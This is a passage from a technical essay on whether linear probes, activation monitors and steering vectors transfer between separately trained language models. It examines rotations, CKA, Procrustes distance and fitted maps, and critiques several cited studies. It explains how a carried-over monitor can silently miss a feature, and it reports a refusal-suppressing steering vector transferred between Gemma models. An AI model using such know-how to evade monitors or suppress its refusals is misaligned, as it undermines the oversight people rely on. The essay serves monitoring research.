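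They then checked whether one model could use another's activations. They gave a German model a prompt asking for the capital of one country, and replaced its activations at the country's name with an English model's activations for a different country. The replacement counted as a success if it raised the probability of the second country's capital. Across five target languages, rotated activations succeeded in 66 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 76 to 98 percent for the target model's own activations. These figures are somewhat inflated because Zhou and colleagues chose the first layer to patch separately for each language to get strong results.

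Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English activations succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English activations did clearly worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unrotated activations form a coherent signal pointing in the wrong direction, which would resemble the borrowed probe that scores 0.20 in the example above.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) is the most detailed study of rotation between separately trained models. It uses nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a public language model with six layers and a width of 512. It also uses several copies of a toy transformer that tracks nested brackets, with 104,000 parameters and a width of 64.

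McCann tested sparse autoencoders instead of probes, but an autoencoder's encoder works much like a large bank of linear probes. It takes the dot product of the activation with one weight vector per feature and sets negative results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the dictionary directions. Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

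An autoencoder trained on one Pythia copy reconstructed the other copies poorly. Its average explained variance on them ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was negative from the third layer onward. A single fitted rotation raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. In the toy model, one rotation raised explained variance from below zero to within 0.025 of the autoencoder's score on its own copy.

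However, good reconstruction is weaker evidence than it seems. In the toy model, the autoencoders also reconstructed random Gaussian noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as real activations. A rotation could therefore restore reconstruction by matching only the overall spread of two sets of activations, without matching individual features.

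McCann also measured whether each feature was active on the same tokens in different copies, which is more relevant to a probe. In Pythia, the average correlation was 0.01–0.08 before rotation and 0.25–0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15 to 51 percent of features correlated above 0.5. Rotation therefore improves the match considerably, but many features still agree poorly. McCann attributes the remaining disagreement to a smaller difference between the copies that no rotation can remove.

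### How random are the rotations?

McCann also makes the stronger claim that the rotations between copies are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. In Pythia, the distance ‖R − I‖ between a fitted rotation R and the identity matrix averages 31.99, while the expected distance for a random rotation of the same dimension is 32.00. The eigenvalues of the fitted rotations are also spread around the unit circle as they would be for random rotations.

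These tests can't establish the claim. The squared distance equals 2d − 2 Tr(R), so it shows only that the diagonal entries of R sum to about zero. A nonrandom matrix that shifts every coordinate by one place also has a distance of exactly 32.00 and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann checked that the fitted rotations are not close to any such reordering of coordinates, but other kinds of structure could pass all three tests. Also, in directions where activations barely vary, the data barely constrain the rotation, so noise would make part of almost any fitted rotation look random.

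McCann's blog post about the study, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), lists this as one of the two findings most in need of scrutiny. Whether the rotation is uniformly random matters little for probes, because a rotation far from the identity breaks direct transfer either way.

The other finding comes from two stages of one Pythia training run, after 3,000 and 143,000 steps. At the one layer tested, an autoencoder trained on one stage and applied to the other had an explained variance of −0.86, compared with 0.907 on its own stage. A rotation raised the −0.86 to 0.73. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, so by the formula above, the average cosine between a coordinate axis and its rotated version was about 0.72, or an angle of 44 degrees. In the toy model, an autoencoder moved from step 30,000 to step 58,000 kept an explained variance of 0.90 to 0.95 without a rotation.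 This fits the idea that coordinates change less as training goes on, although a single pair of Pythia checkpoints is very little evidence.

### Matching decoders in rotated spaces

One result seems to contradict the rest of the study. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia copy and compared their decoder directions, at least 99 percent of features at the intermediate layers had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a feature in the other copy. The similarity to the closest feature averaged 0.91 to 0.93. For the toy model, the figures were 98 percent and 0.89. Other researchers have taken numbers like these as evidence that separately trained models learn the same features.

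McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders work in rotated coordinates. This explanation can't be complete, because a decoder has to rebuild activations in the same space its encoder reads them from. If one copy's space is a rotated version of another's, its decoder directions should be rotated too, and their cosines with the originals should be around 1/√512, or 0.04. Even the best match for a given direction among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.16.

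A more likely explanation is that the autoencoders started training from the same random decoder directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that these directions may hardly move. In an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B, most directions were still close to their starting values after 5 percent of training, when explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. When they forced every direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value throughout training, the autoencoder still reached an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 without the constraint.

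If McCann started every autoencoder from the same random directions, the decoders could match because of that shared start, even if the models were not similar. If two directions drifted independently from the same starting direction and each kept a cosine of 0.96 with it, their cosine with each other would be about 0.92.

The match is also suspiciously good compared with results on a single model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random seeds, and in one case the autoencoders shared only 30 percent of their features. Even allowing for different ways of counting a match, it would be odd for autoencoders on different models to agree far more than autoencoders on the same model, unless they had something else in common.

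This is a guess, because McCann doesn't report the autoencoders' starting seeds, but repeating the comparison with different seeds would test it. The failed reconstruction and its repair are valid either way, since neither relies on the decoders matching. If the guess is right, though, decoder cosine is a doubtful measure of whether two models share features.

### Steering vectors

Steering vectors have the same problem. A change of coordinates generally transforms them differently from probe weights, but a rotation transforms both in the same way.

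McCann built steering vectors from differences between class averages in one toy model and added them, without rotation, to other copies of it. The copies had identical, frozen input and output weights, so some directions meant the same thing in all of them. A vector for bracket-nesting depth, which the shared output weights fix, worked about as well in other copies as in its own. A vector that suppressed the model's flag for invalid sequences needed about four times the strength in other copies. A third vector, related to closing brackets, had no effect on its own model at low strength but cut accuracy in the others by 18 percentage points.

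The Pythia copies shared no weights. Vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers all changed the output of other copies 1.8 to 10 times as much as that of the copy they came from.

The Pythia experiment shows that unrotated vectors disturb other models strongly and in uncontrolled ways. It doesn't show that a vector for positive sentiment makes other models negative, as McCann's term "inverted" transfer suggests. The experiment measured KL divergence, or how far the model's predicted probabilities move, which is never negative and doesn't distinguish a reversal of sentiment from gibberish. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first but gives no results for rotated vectors, and the blog post lists the improvement as a prediction.

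### Low agreement between empathy probes

Unaligned coordinates have also been used to explain results that they can't explain. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) trained mean-shift probes for empathy on Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B. The training data were pairs of texts generated by other models, one putting a person's needs first and the other putting the task first. On 15 held-out pairs, the probes at the best layers reached an AUROC of 1.0 for Phi-3 and Qwen and 0.996 for Dolphin.

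Cadile then tested the probes on 12 new Phi-3 responses that people had rated for empathy. The scores from Phi-3's own probe correlated with the ratings at 0.71. The agreement across models was −0.06 for Qwen's probe and 0.18 for Dolphin's. Cadile concludes that the models hold the same concept in "isomorphic but unaligned subspaces", and that transfer would require a map such as a Procrustes rotation.

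But the three models have widths of 3,072, 3,584 and 4,096, so one model's probe could not have scored another's activations directly. Qwen's and Dolphin's probes each scored their own model's activations for each response. Rotating either model's activations along with its probe would have left every score unchanged, so a missing rotation can't explain the disagreement.

Part of it may be chance, since with 12 responses a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with true values from about −0.44 to 0.68. The probes may also have learned different things. The paired texts differed in tone and focus as well as in empathy, so probes that relied on different mixtures of the three could all separate the test pairs perfectly but disagree on other kinds of responses. Step 4 of the argument would then fail, because it requires a direction to detect the same property in both models.

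A control in the same study does bear on direct transfer. Cadile scored the Phi-3 test texts along 100 random directions. The AUROCs averaged 0.50, as expected, but their standard deviation was 0.24, and one in twenty exceeded 0.857. With 15 texts per class, sampling noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.11. The extra spread presumably arises because activations vary mostly in a few directions, some of which also separate the classes, so even a random direction picks up some of the difference. An unmapped probe is close to a random direction in its new model, so a single AUROC of 0.8 after direct transfer is weak evidence that the two models share coordinates.

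### Undoing the rotation

A rotation is easy to undo once we know it. Suppose every activation in model B is Q times the matching activation in model A, where Q is a rotation. Rotations preserve dot products, so

w·h = (Qw)·(Qh)

and the probe Qw gives each input exactly the score in model B that w gave it in model A. In the square, Q turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which is the probe that detects f in model B. Since every score is the same as before, the offset and threshold carry over as well. A later section gives the standard formula for computing Q from anchor texts.

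The failure in this section is therefore real, but it counts only against direct transfer. Anyone who copies probe weights between separately trained models should expect roughly chance performance, as happens between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B even though they have the same width. But the argument for reusing a monitor allows for a map at step 2, and the square satisfies that step perfectly. A stronger objection would need a probe that still fails after a good map. Many features in McCann's Pythia copies agreed poorly even after rotation, which suggests that such probes exist.

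## A high average score can hide a missing feature

A map can undo a rotation because a rotation keeps every feature. If the target model doesn't represent the property that a probe reads, no map can recover it. The missing property barely lowers the similarity score if it accounts for little of the variance. Harvey and colleagues describe CKA as an average over many possible probes, so one probe can fail without changing the score much.

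### CKA as an average over probes

Take n inputs and a target z, which is a list of the n values we would like a probe to output. For a yes-or-no property the values are +1 and −1. X again holds one model's centered activations, so a probe with weights w outputs the list Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximize

(1/n) z·(Xw) − (b/2)‖w‖²

The first term rewards outputs that line up with the target, and the second penalizes large weights with strength b. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Xᵀz/(nb). For a yes-or-no property, Xᵀz adds the activations of the positive examples and subtracts those of the negative ones. Because the activations have mean zero, this vector always points along the difference between the two class averages. The best probe under this objective is therefore the mean-shift probe, up to a scale factor.

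With these weights, the first model's probe outputs XXᵀz/(nb), the model's table of dot products multiplied by the target and divided by nb. For the same target, the second model's best probe outputs YYᵀz/(nb). The dot product of these two output vectors measures how well the probes agree, and it equals zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz times a constant.

If each input is labeled +1 or −1 by a coin flip, the product of two different inputs' labels averages to zero, while each label's square is always 1. Averaging over all possible labelings therefore leaves only the diagonal entries of XXᵀYYᵀ, and their sum, Tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), is the numerator of linear CKA. The denominator comes from each model's average agreement with itself. Linear CKA is thus the normalized average agreement between two models' mean-shift probes for random labels.

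The toy pair from earlier has a CKA of 0.89, but that average hides uneven agreement between the two models. The table lists the outputs for statements A, B, C and D, with the constant factor left out.

| Target | Toy model's outputs | Second model's outputs | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 12, −4, 4, −12 | 4, 4, −4, −4 | 64 | 0.45 |
| Topic | 40, −24, 24, −40 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | 1,024 | 0.97 |

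There are two more independent targets, for a total of four. One gives all the statements the same label, and the other groups A with D and B with C. Both models output zero for each. The average of 64, 1,024, 0 and 0 is 272, the same numerator as before, and topic accounts for 94 percent of it. The score of 0.89 therefore mostly reflects agreement about topic. The two probes agree much less on truth, because the toy model's mean-shift probe for truth also picks up topic.

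Both probes in this derivation are native, meaning that each is fitted to its own model, and both use the same labels. A high CKA therefore suggests that retrained probes will tend to agree, but not that one model's probe will work on the other. The two squares in the previous section have a CKA of 1, so their native probes agree for every target, but the probe borrowed from one performs at chance on the other.

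It is fair to criticize the use of random labels, since the properties people want to monitor aren't assigned at random. Harvey and colleagues give a more general formula, Tr(K_X K_z K_Y), where K_X and K_Y are the two tables divided by nb and K_z records how the labels of different inputs tend to vary together. They sketch a version in which similar inputs tend to get similar labels. Standard CKA doesn't use any information about labels, so it weights a direction that matters for safety only by its variance.

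### Why variance counts so much

The penalty on large weights favors high-variance directions. A probe can produce a large output with a small weight along a direction where activations vary widely, but it needs a large weight to produce the same output where they vary little. The best probe therefore gives a weaker signal along low-variance directions. The agreement multiplies two of these weakened signals, so low-variance directions contribute very little to CKA.

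CCA comes from the same calculation, but it penalizes the size of the outputs, ‖Xw‖²/n, instead of the size of the weights. The probe can then amplify a weak feature without penalty, so every direction the model uses counts equally. Ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights, penalizes both outputs and weights and falls in between.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) draws the same contrast between CKA and the accuracy of an unpenalized linear readout, which does not depend on how variance is distributed. A practitioner's probe is usually closer to the unpenalized readout, because a monitor can have large weights as long as it separates the classes. Alpman and Altun found that native probes in language models put a sizable share of their weight on low-variance directions.

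### Ten shared features and one private feature

Suppose inputs have twelve unrelated properties, f₁ to f₁₂, each equal to +1 or −1. We use 4,096 inputs, one for each combination. Model A has eleven coordinates. The first ten hold f₁ to f₁₀, multiplied by √10 so that each has a variance of 10, and the last holds f₁₁ with a variance of 1. Model B is the same except that its last coordinate holds f₁₂.

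Each property forms a pattern across the inputs. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the models' tables of dot products, and after dividing the tables by n, the eigenvalues are the variances. The ten shared patterns each add 10 × 10 to the numerator of CKA, for a total of 1,000. The private patterns add nothing because f₁₁ and f₁₂ are uncorrelated. Each table has a squared norm of 10 × 10² + 1² = 1,001, so

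CKA = 1,000 / 1,001 ≈ 0.999

A probe for f₁₁ has an AUROC of 1.0 on model A. On model B, no probe can do better than 0.5, whether it is copied from A, mapped from A's activation space to B's, or retrained on B, because B's activations don't depend on f₁₁.

Controls for inflated scores don't help here. With 4,096 inputs and eleven dimensions, shuffling one model's inputs would lower CKA to about 0.003, so calibrating against that baseline would barely change the 0.999. The score correctly summarizes the average. If each model had fifty private features instead of one, a third of its variance would be private, but CKA would still be 1,000/1,050, or about 0.95.

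A rotation fitted between these two models can also make the failure hard to notice. The best rotation matches the ten shared coordinates, so it has to map B's last coordinate to A's last coordinate. The carried probe for f₁₁ then reads f₁₂, or its opposite. Its outputs on B are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, just as they were on A, so someone who checked only the distribution of scores would think the probe still worked.

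Ten of the individual canonical correlations are 1 and one is 0, which reveals the problem even though the average is 0.91. Comparing the two models' eigenvalues would miss it, because the lists are identical. *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) reports a similar mismatch between an image encoder and a text encoder. The eigenvalues that describe how each encoder's neighborhoods are organized were nearly the same, but the corresponding eigenvectors showed almost no one-to-one match.

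### The best and worst targets

Harvey and colleagues also work out the targets on which two models agree most and least. Among targets of length 1, the highest and lowest agreement are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X)

This follows because zᵀK_X K_Y z depends only on the symmetric part of K_X K_Y, and for a symmetric matrix such an expression is largest and smallest at eigenvectors. For the toy pair, again without the constant factor, the largest eigenvalue is 265, and its eigenvector is a target close to topic. Among mixtures of truth and topic, agreement is lowest for a target close to truth, at 6.8, which is about 1/39 of the largest value.

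The worst case over all possible targets is not very informative, though. Centering forces a probe's outputs to zero when every input has the same label, so the minimum can never be above zero, even when a model is compared with itself. A value of zero may mean that one model lacks a feature or that neither has it. A negative value means that two probes fitted to the same labels tend to produce opposite outputs.

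For a monitor, it is more useful to check whether the target model holds the one pattern that the source probe reads. The probe's outputs on the anchor texts can serve as z, which requires no labels. One fits a linear regression from the target's activations to those outputs and measures how much of their variance it explains on held-out texts. In the example, the regression explains all of the variance for a probe that reads f₁ and none for one that reads f₁₁. Harvey and colleagues mention fixed targets as a possible way to compare systems but don't develop the idea. The check works only if the property the probe detects varies among the anchor texts. If none of them is about malware, a malware probe's outputs on them are mostly noise.

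### Procrustes distance as a stricter test

Harvey and colleagues also relate Procrustes distance to the average decoding distance D², which is the mean squared gap between the outputs of the two models' best probes. If p is the normalized Procrustes distance used earlier, which runs from 0 to 2, and both tables are scaled so that their diagonals sum to 1, then

p²/R ≤ D² ≤ (4p − p²)/R

R is the participation ratio of the difference between the two tables, which is roughly the number of patterns on which the models differ. It equals the square of the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values, divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Under this scaling, R is at least 2.

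By the right-hand inequality, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the two models' probes give similar outputs on average. The reverse holds only when R is small. Suppose we keep the ten shared features unchanged and give each model 1,000 private features, each with a variance of 0.3. CKA is then 1,000/1,090, or 0.92, and D² is about 0.001. Yet three quarters of each model's variance is private, and the Procrustes distance is 1.5 out of a possible 2. Many small disagreements barely affect the average because it squares their variances, while Procrustes distance adds the variances without squaring them.

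Procrustes distance also limits how large a missing feature can be. If a feature is completely absent from the target, no rotation of the target's activations can reproduce it, so its whole share of the source's variance counts toward p. That share can therefore be at most p. In the example with one private feature, p is 0.02 and the missing feature's share is 0.01. This limit is weak for a model with thousands of dimensions, where a useful feature may account for far less than 1 percent of the variance.

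### What language models don't share

The examples so far are constructed, and real models might share everything worth probing. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, split the geometry of language models into shared and private parts and trained probes on each.

The experiment uses the models' outputs instead of their activations. Each prompt gives a probability distribution over the next token, and Picozzi measured the distance between two prompts by

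2 arccos Σ √(pₐqₐ)

where pₐ and qₐ are the probabilities of token a after each prompt. This is the Fisher–Rao distance, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. It is computed within one model, so it can be compared across models with different vocabularies. The probes saw each prompt only as a list of its distances to 40 anchor prompts, and they predicted which of eight topics it belonged to.

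Picozzi computed the shared part by replacing each model's distances with their ranks and averaging the tables over the models. A model's private part is what remains of its table after statistically removing this average. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.125.

| Probe reads | Accuracy on its own model | Accuracy on other models |
|---|---|---|
| The full geometry | 0.724 | 0.659 |
| The private part | 0.407 | 0.091 |

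A probe that used only the shared part scored 0.700. On prompts from what appear to be the same eight topic templates, the models' output geometries had an average CKA of 0.975.

Picozzi defined the private parts by removing what the models have in common, so they are bound to transfer badly. Deviations from a common average also tend to cancel out, so one model's deviation is on the whole slightly opposed to another's, which may be why accuracy fell below chance. The 0.407 figure is more interesting because it is more than three times what guessing would give. The private part therefore contains a good deal of information about topic, but in a form that is useless on another model. Ordinary training does not separate the private part of the signal from the shared part, and the probe will use both if both help.

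Full probes for topic keep 89 percent of their above-chance accuracy on other models, since the shared part is nearly sufficient. Picozzi also compared both parts with a separate sentence encoder's measure of which prompts are similar in meaning. On factual questions, the shared part correlated with this measure at 0.440 and the private part at 0.051. Probes for properties close to ordinary meaning may therefore transfer fairly well. These results don't show the same for a monitor of something less tied to the text's meaning, such as whether a model is about to change its answer.

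The results may also show more similarity between models than a study of activations would. On natural text, the correlation between models' distance rankings was 0.88 for outputs but 0.62 for middle-layer activations, which are closer to what a monitor reads.

### CKA and probe accuracy in vision models

Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether CKA predicts how well linear probes do by training probes on the frozen features of eight image models to estimate the angles of finger joints from photographs of hands. Across the 28 pairs of models, the rank correlation between CKA and the difference in the probes' R² (the share of variance in the angles that a probe explains) was 0.03 (p = 0.88).

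The most similar pair, DINOv2 and DINOv3, had a CKA of 0.881, and their probes differed by 0.033. The least similar pair, SigLIP 2 and CLIP, had a CKA of 0.412, and their probes differed by only 0.008.

Shkolnikov suggests dimension as a partial explanation. The features have about a thousand dimensions and the target has only five, so many different arrangements can support an equally accurate readout. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, in an extreme case, two models can compute exactly the same function while their linear CKA approaches zero.

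The correlation of 0.03 is weaker evidence than it looks. Five of the eight models had nearly equal accuracy, and the largest difference between any two was 0.08, so there was little variation for CKA to predict. With only 28 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.40, and the real uncertainty is greater because the pairs share models and so aren't independent.

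Shkolnikov trained a new probe on each model, so the study tests decodability and not whether a probe transfers between models. Two of these probes could be equally accurate and still disagree, because each explains only about half of the variance in the angles and they could make different mistakes. Harvey and colleagues' result concerns agreement between outputs, so it doesn't conflict with Shkolnikov's finding. But Shkolnikov's finding does count against using CKA to decide whether a new model still represents a property well enough to monitor.

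### A guarantee that holds only at equality

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, meaning that if two representations are similar, any given task can be done equally well from either one. This seems to contradict the points above.

The proof is sound, but it uses "similar" in a special sense. Two representations are similar if, once we know either one, the other adds no information about the input. In symbols, I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0, where X now stands for the input and Z₁ and Z₂ for the two representations. Functional similarity is the same condition with a task's label in place of the input. Similar representations are therefore functionally similar for any label that is a function of the input, since a representation that adds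 no information about the input adds none about the label. Almudévar and Ortega say in a footnote that they mean perfect equivalence.

The theorem doesn't apply to the two models with a CKA of 0.999 because they don't meet this condition. Even if we know B's activation for an input, A's activation gives us exactly one more bit of information, the value of f₁₁.

Real transformers may have the opposite problem and meet the condition too easily. Picozzi cites earlier work showing that, under mild assumptions, different prompts almost always produce different activations in a transformer. If so, an activation determines the prompt, and nearly any two such models count as similar when the readout can be arbitrarily complicated. Any property of the prompt can then be recovered from the activation in principle, but perhaps not by any linear probe or linear map, which is what matters for reusing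 a linear monitor.

Almudévar and Ortega handle this with a second version of the theorem, which restricts the readouts and maps to a chosen family, such as affine maps. Two representations are then similar only if that family contains a lossless map in each direction. With such a map, a source probe transfers exactly, as it did for the rotated square.

Almudévar and Ortega measure similarity as the share of variance in one model's activations that a map from the other can explain. They compute this in both directions and take the lower value. For the pair with one private feature, the best affine map explains 100/101 of the variance, so the score is 0.99. The guarantee holds only at a score of 1, and a feature can be missing even at a score this high.

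A score of 0.95 leaves 5 percent of the variance unexplained, which could include any feature that accounts for up to 5 percent. In a model of width 4,096, that equals the combined variance of about 205 average directions, or of more directions if the missing ones vary less than average.

Two models can have a CKA of about 0.95 even when one lacks a feature that the other represents. Suppose the source represents ten equally strong, unrelated features and the target represents nine of them. CKA is 9/√90, or 0.949, but a probe that monitors the tenth feature can't work on the target. Probes for the other nine features could all be moved safely from the target to the source, but CKA is symmetric, so its value is the same in both directions.

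Almudévar and Ortega also tested the relationship between representational and functional similarity on 12,459 pairs of layers from image classifiers. They counted a pair as functionally similar if a trained map could join one network's early layers to the other's later layers and keep more than 95 percent of the original accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, nearly all pairs met this threshold. Many pairs with low representational similarity also met it, so high representational similarity was not necessary for functional similarity.

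This is encouraging for image classification, but the test was easier than reusing a monitor. The networks had been trained on the same task used in the test, and class differences account for much of the variance in such networks, especially near the output. The maps for that test were also trained with the task's labels, which could guide the fit toward the features the classifier used, while a map fitted without labels lacks that guidance.

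## Maps between models and what they carry

Step 2 of the argument is that a simple map links the coordinates of two models with similar geometry. Several kinds of map can do this, and most start from the same data. We run n anchor texts through both models and stack the activations into two matrices, T for the target model and S for the source model, with one row per text. After subtracting each column's mean, we look for a function that maps each row of T close to the matching row of S.

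### Rotations

The orthogonal Procrustes map is the matrix R that minimizes

‖TR − S‖

among all rotations and reflections. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses the map to bring a model's activations for other languages closer to those for English, gives the standard solution. One computes TᵀS and takes its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, which splits the matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation. Dropping the stretch leaves R = UVᵀ. This works because the squared norm equals ‖T‖² + ‖S‖² minus twice the sum of the products of matching entries in TR and S. No rotation changes the first two terms, and UVᵀ makes the last one as large as possible.

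In the earlier example of the square, the source model placed an input at (f, n) and the target placed it at (−n, f). For those four inputs, TᵀS has the rows (0, −4) and (4, 0). Both singular values are 4, so R has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying (−n, f) by R gives (f, n), the source model's coordinates.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists the method's limits as needing paired examples, a linear relationship, and two spaces of equal width. The widths don't strictly have to match. If they differ, TᵀS is rectangular, but UVᵀ still exists and maps the narrower space into the wider one without distorting it. Alpman and Altun fitted Procrustes maps between models of different widths.

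### Affine, ridge, whitened and nonlinear maps

An affine map turns h into hW + c, where W can be any matrix and c is a constant vector. Researchers often call it a stitch because it can join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. It can stretch and skew a space as well as rotate it, so the best affine map always fits the anchors at least as closely as the best rotation. For example, the affine map from (x, y) to (x − y, y/2, y/2) maps the toy parallelogram exactly onto the rectangle, which no rotation can do.

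The drawback is the number of free values. Between two models of width 4,096, W has 16.8 million entries, and a few hundred anchors allow many perfect fits, most of them useless on new text. Ridge regression therefore minimizes ‖TW − S‖² + λ‖W‖², where λ sets the penalty on large entries. The solution is

W = (TᵀT + λI)⁻¹TᵀS

A whitened map first rescales both spaces so that activations vary equally in every direction, then fits a rotation. A nonlinear map is usually a small neural network trained on the same pairs.

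A map with lower error can be less useful. For their pairs of monolingual models, Zhou and colleagues found that a rotation cut the mean squared error from 2.258 to 0.689, while a neural network cut it to 0.456 and an affine map to 0.439. Yet the rotation matched more sentences to their correct translations than either of the others. They attribute this to rotations preserving every angle. Alpman and Altun found that probes also transfer best through rotations, and the next section gives a possible explanation.

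### Folding a probe into one weight vector

To use a source probe with weights w and offset b on a mapped activation, we compute

w·(hW + c) + b = (Ww)·h + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the target, with weights Ww and offset w·c + b. We can compute these once and discard the map, but a nonlinear map has to run on every input.

In the toy example, the source is the three-dimensional model, with the probe (1, 0, 0) for truth, and the target is the two-dimensional model. The affine map above converts the probe to (1, −1), the direction that logistic regression found using the target's own labels. This probe gives both true statements a score of 1 and both false ones −1. The best rotation converts the original probe to about (0.80, −0.59) instead. The true statements then score 1.22 and 0.38 and the false ones −0.38 and −1.22, so the AUROC is still 1.0, but the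 margin is smaller.

For ridge regression, the folded weights are

Ww = (TᵀT + λI)⁻¹Tᵀ(Sw)

Sw contains the source probe's scores on the anchor texts, centered like the activations. So a probe carried by a ridge map is identical to a new probe trained on the target's activations to predict the old probe's scores on those unlabeled texts. This is essentially the regression suggested earlier for checking whether the target contains the pattern a probe uses, so it has the same weakness when the anchor texts contain no examples of the property.

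A steering vector is a displacement within the source's space, so we push it forward through the opposite map, from source to target, and the constant c cancels. For the toy pair, the truth vector (1, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the folded probe (1, −1). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) calls these two rules the probe law and the steering law. They differ only for maps that stretch or skew.

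### What few anchors and unequal widths lose

After centering, 600 anchor texts span at most 599 dimensions. In a model of width 4,096, they give no information about the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 3,497. Procrustes maps these dimensions with an arbitrary rotation and ridge regression maps them to zero, so any part of a probe that depends on them turns into noise or disappears.

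Using only 600 anchor texts seems to reduce probe transfer moderately, probably because those texts already cover the few directions in which activations mostly vary. When Alpman and Altun increased the number of anchors from 600 to 20,000, the transfer score rose only from 0.88 to 0.89 for their mean-shift probes, and from 0.82 to 0.86 for their logistic probes.

Mapping between models of unequal width loses information in a similar way. If the source has a width of 4,096 and the target 2,560, target activations mapped into the source's space vary in at most 2,560 dimensions, and the part of the probe that reads the remaining dimensions contributes only a constant. If the target is wider, the map can preserve all of the source's dimensions, but probes carried over from the source can read only some of the target's directions.

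The content of the anchor texts can matter more than their number. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) trained linear classifiers on one model's text embeddings (vectors that summarize a whole text) and applied them unchanged to mapped embeddings from another model. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia descriptions sorted into 14 types, accuracy stayed near 99 percent when they fitted the map on texts from the same dataset. When they fitted it on Wikipedia text and film reviews instead, accuracy dropped to 54, 67 or 80 percent, depending on the pair of models. Adding just 128 DBpedia texts to those used for fitting brought accuracy back to between 94 and 97 percent.

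Gorbett and Jana conclude that a map fitted on unrelated text recovers most of the accuracy. This is reasonable for news topics, where the map reached 71 to 86 percent against 92 or 93, but too favorable for DBpedia. When transferring a monitor, the easiest improvement may be to fit the map partly on unlabeled texts that resemble the monitor's inputs.

### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting a map at all. They replace an input's activation h with a list of its cosine similarities to the activations a₁, …, aₖ of k anchor inputs:

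r = (cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, aₖ))

The list has k entries regardless of the model's width, so a probe trained on the source's lists can be applied directly to the target's lists. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a model's activations changes none of the entries, but adding a constant vector changes them, so the activations need centering first.

Suppose the anchors in the square are the two inputs with f = 1. Every input then has the list ((f + n)/2, (f − n)/2) in both models, and a probe that adds the two entries returns f in both. The method doesn't help if one space is a stretched version of the other, because stretching changes angles. The cosine between statements A and B is −0.87 in the two-dimensional toy model and −0.33 in the three-dimensional one, even though an affine map links the two models exactly.

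Moschella and colleagues tried this on Word2Vec and FastText, two older sets of word vectors, with about 20,000 shared words and 300 randomly chosen anchors. A word's raw vectors in the two sets had an average cosine of 0.01, while its lists of similarities to the anchors had an average cosine of 0.86. A word's list in one set was usually closest to the same word's list in the other. The two sets agreed much less on neighborhoods, and the overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbors in each averaged 34 to 39 percent.

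They recommend drawing anchors from every class in a classification task, because an input's list records only how it relates to the anchors. The DBpedia result suggests doing the same for fitted maps, for the same reason. Bakker and Louizos built their portable monitors on the anchor method, and a later section covers how well the monitors work.

### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

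Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) make step 2 explicit in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They claim that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map approximately turns the activations at some layer of the first model into those at some layer of the second.

Their explanation is that the training data give rise to a universal set of features, and that each model stores a projection of these features into its own smaller space. If both models activate the same features with the same strengths, undoing the first model's projection and applying the second's gives an affine map between them. But undoing a projection recovers only the information it kept. The earlier pair of models, with ten shared features and one private feature each, is fully consistent with this explanation, yet no map from one model recovers the other's private feature.

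One piece of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They used linear regression to predict the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B from the dictionary of one trained on Gemma 2 9B. The error had a norm of about 114, far below that for random matrices, and they treat this as strong support. But each dictionary has 16,384 entries. If every entry has length 1, as is usual for these autoencoders, the whole 2B dictionary has a norm of only 128, and regressing 16,384 random directions on 3,584 unrelated columns would leave an error of about 113. The result is therefore about what chance would produce, presumably because entries with the same index in the two dictionaries are unrelated. The random matrices probably did worse because their entries were larger.

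The steering experiments are better evidence. Bello and colleagues fitted maps on ten million tokens of text and used them to transfer a refusal-suppressing vector between the two Gemma models. In both directions, the transferred vector worked about as well as the native one, though they averaged over only 15 responses at each steering strength. On a set of multiple-choice questions about a model's own inclinations, vectors transferred from the 2B model changed the 9B model's answers in much the same way as its own vectors did. Bello and colleagues also cite concurrent work that got mixed or negative results with affine maps.

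### Stitching models of different sizes

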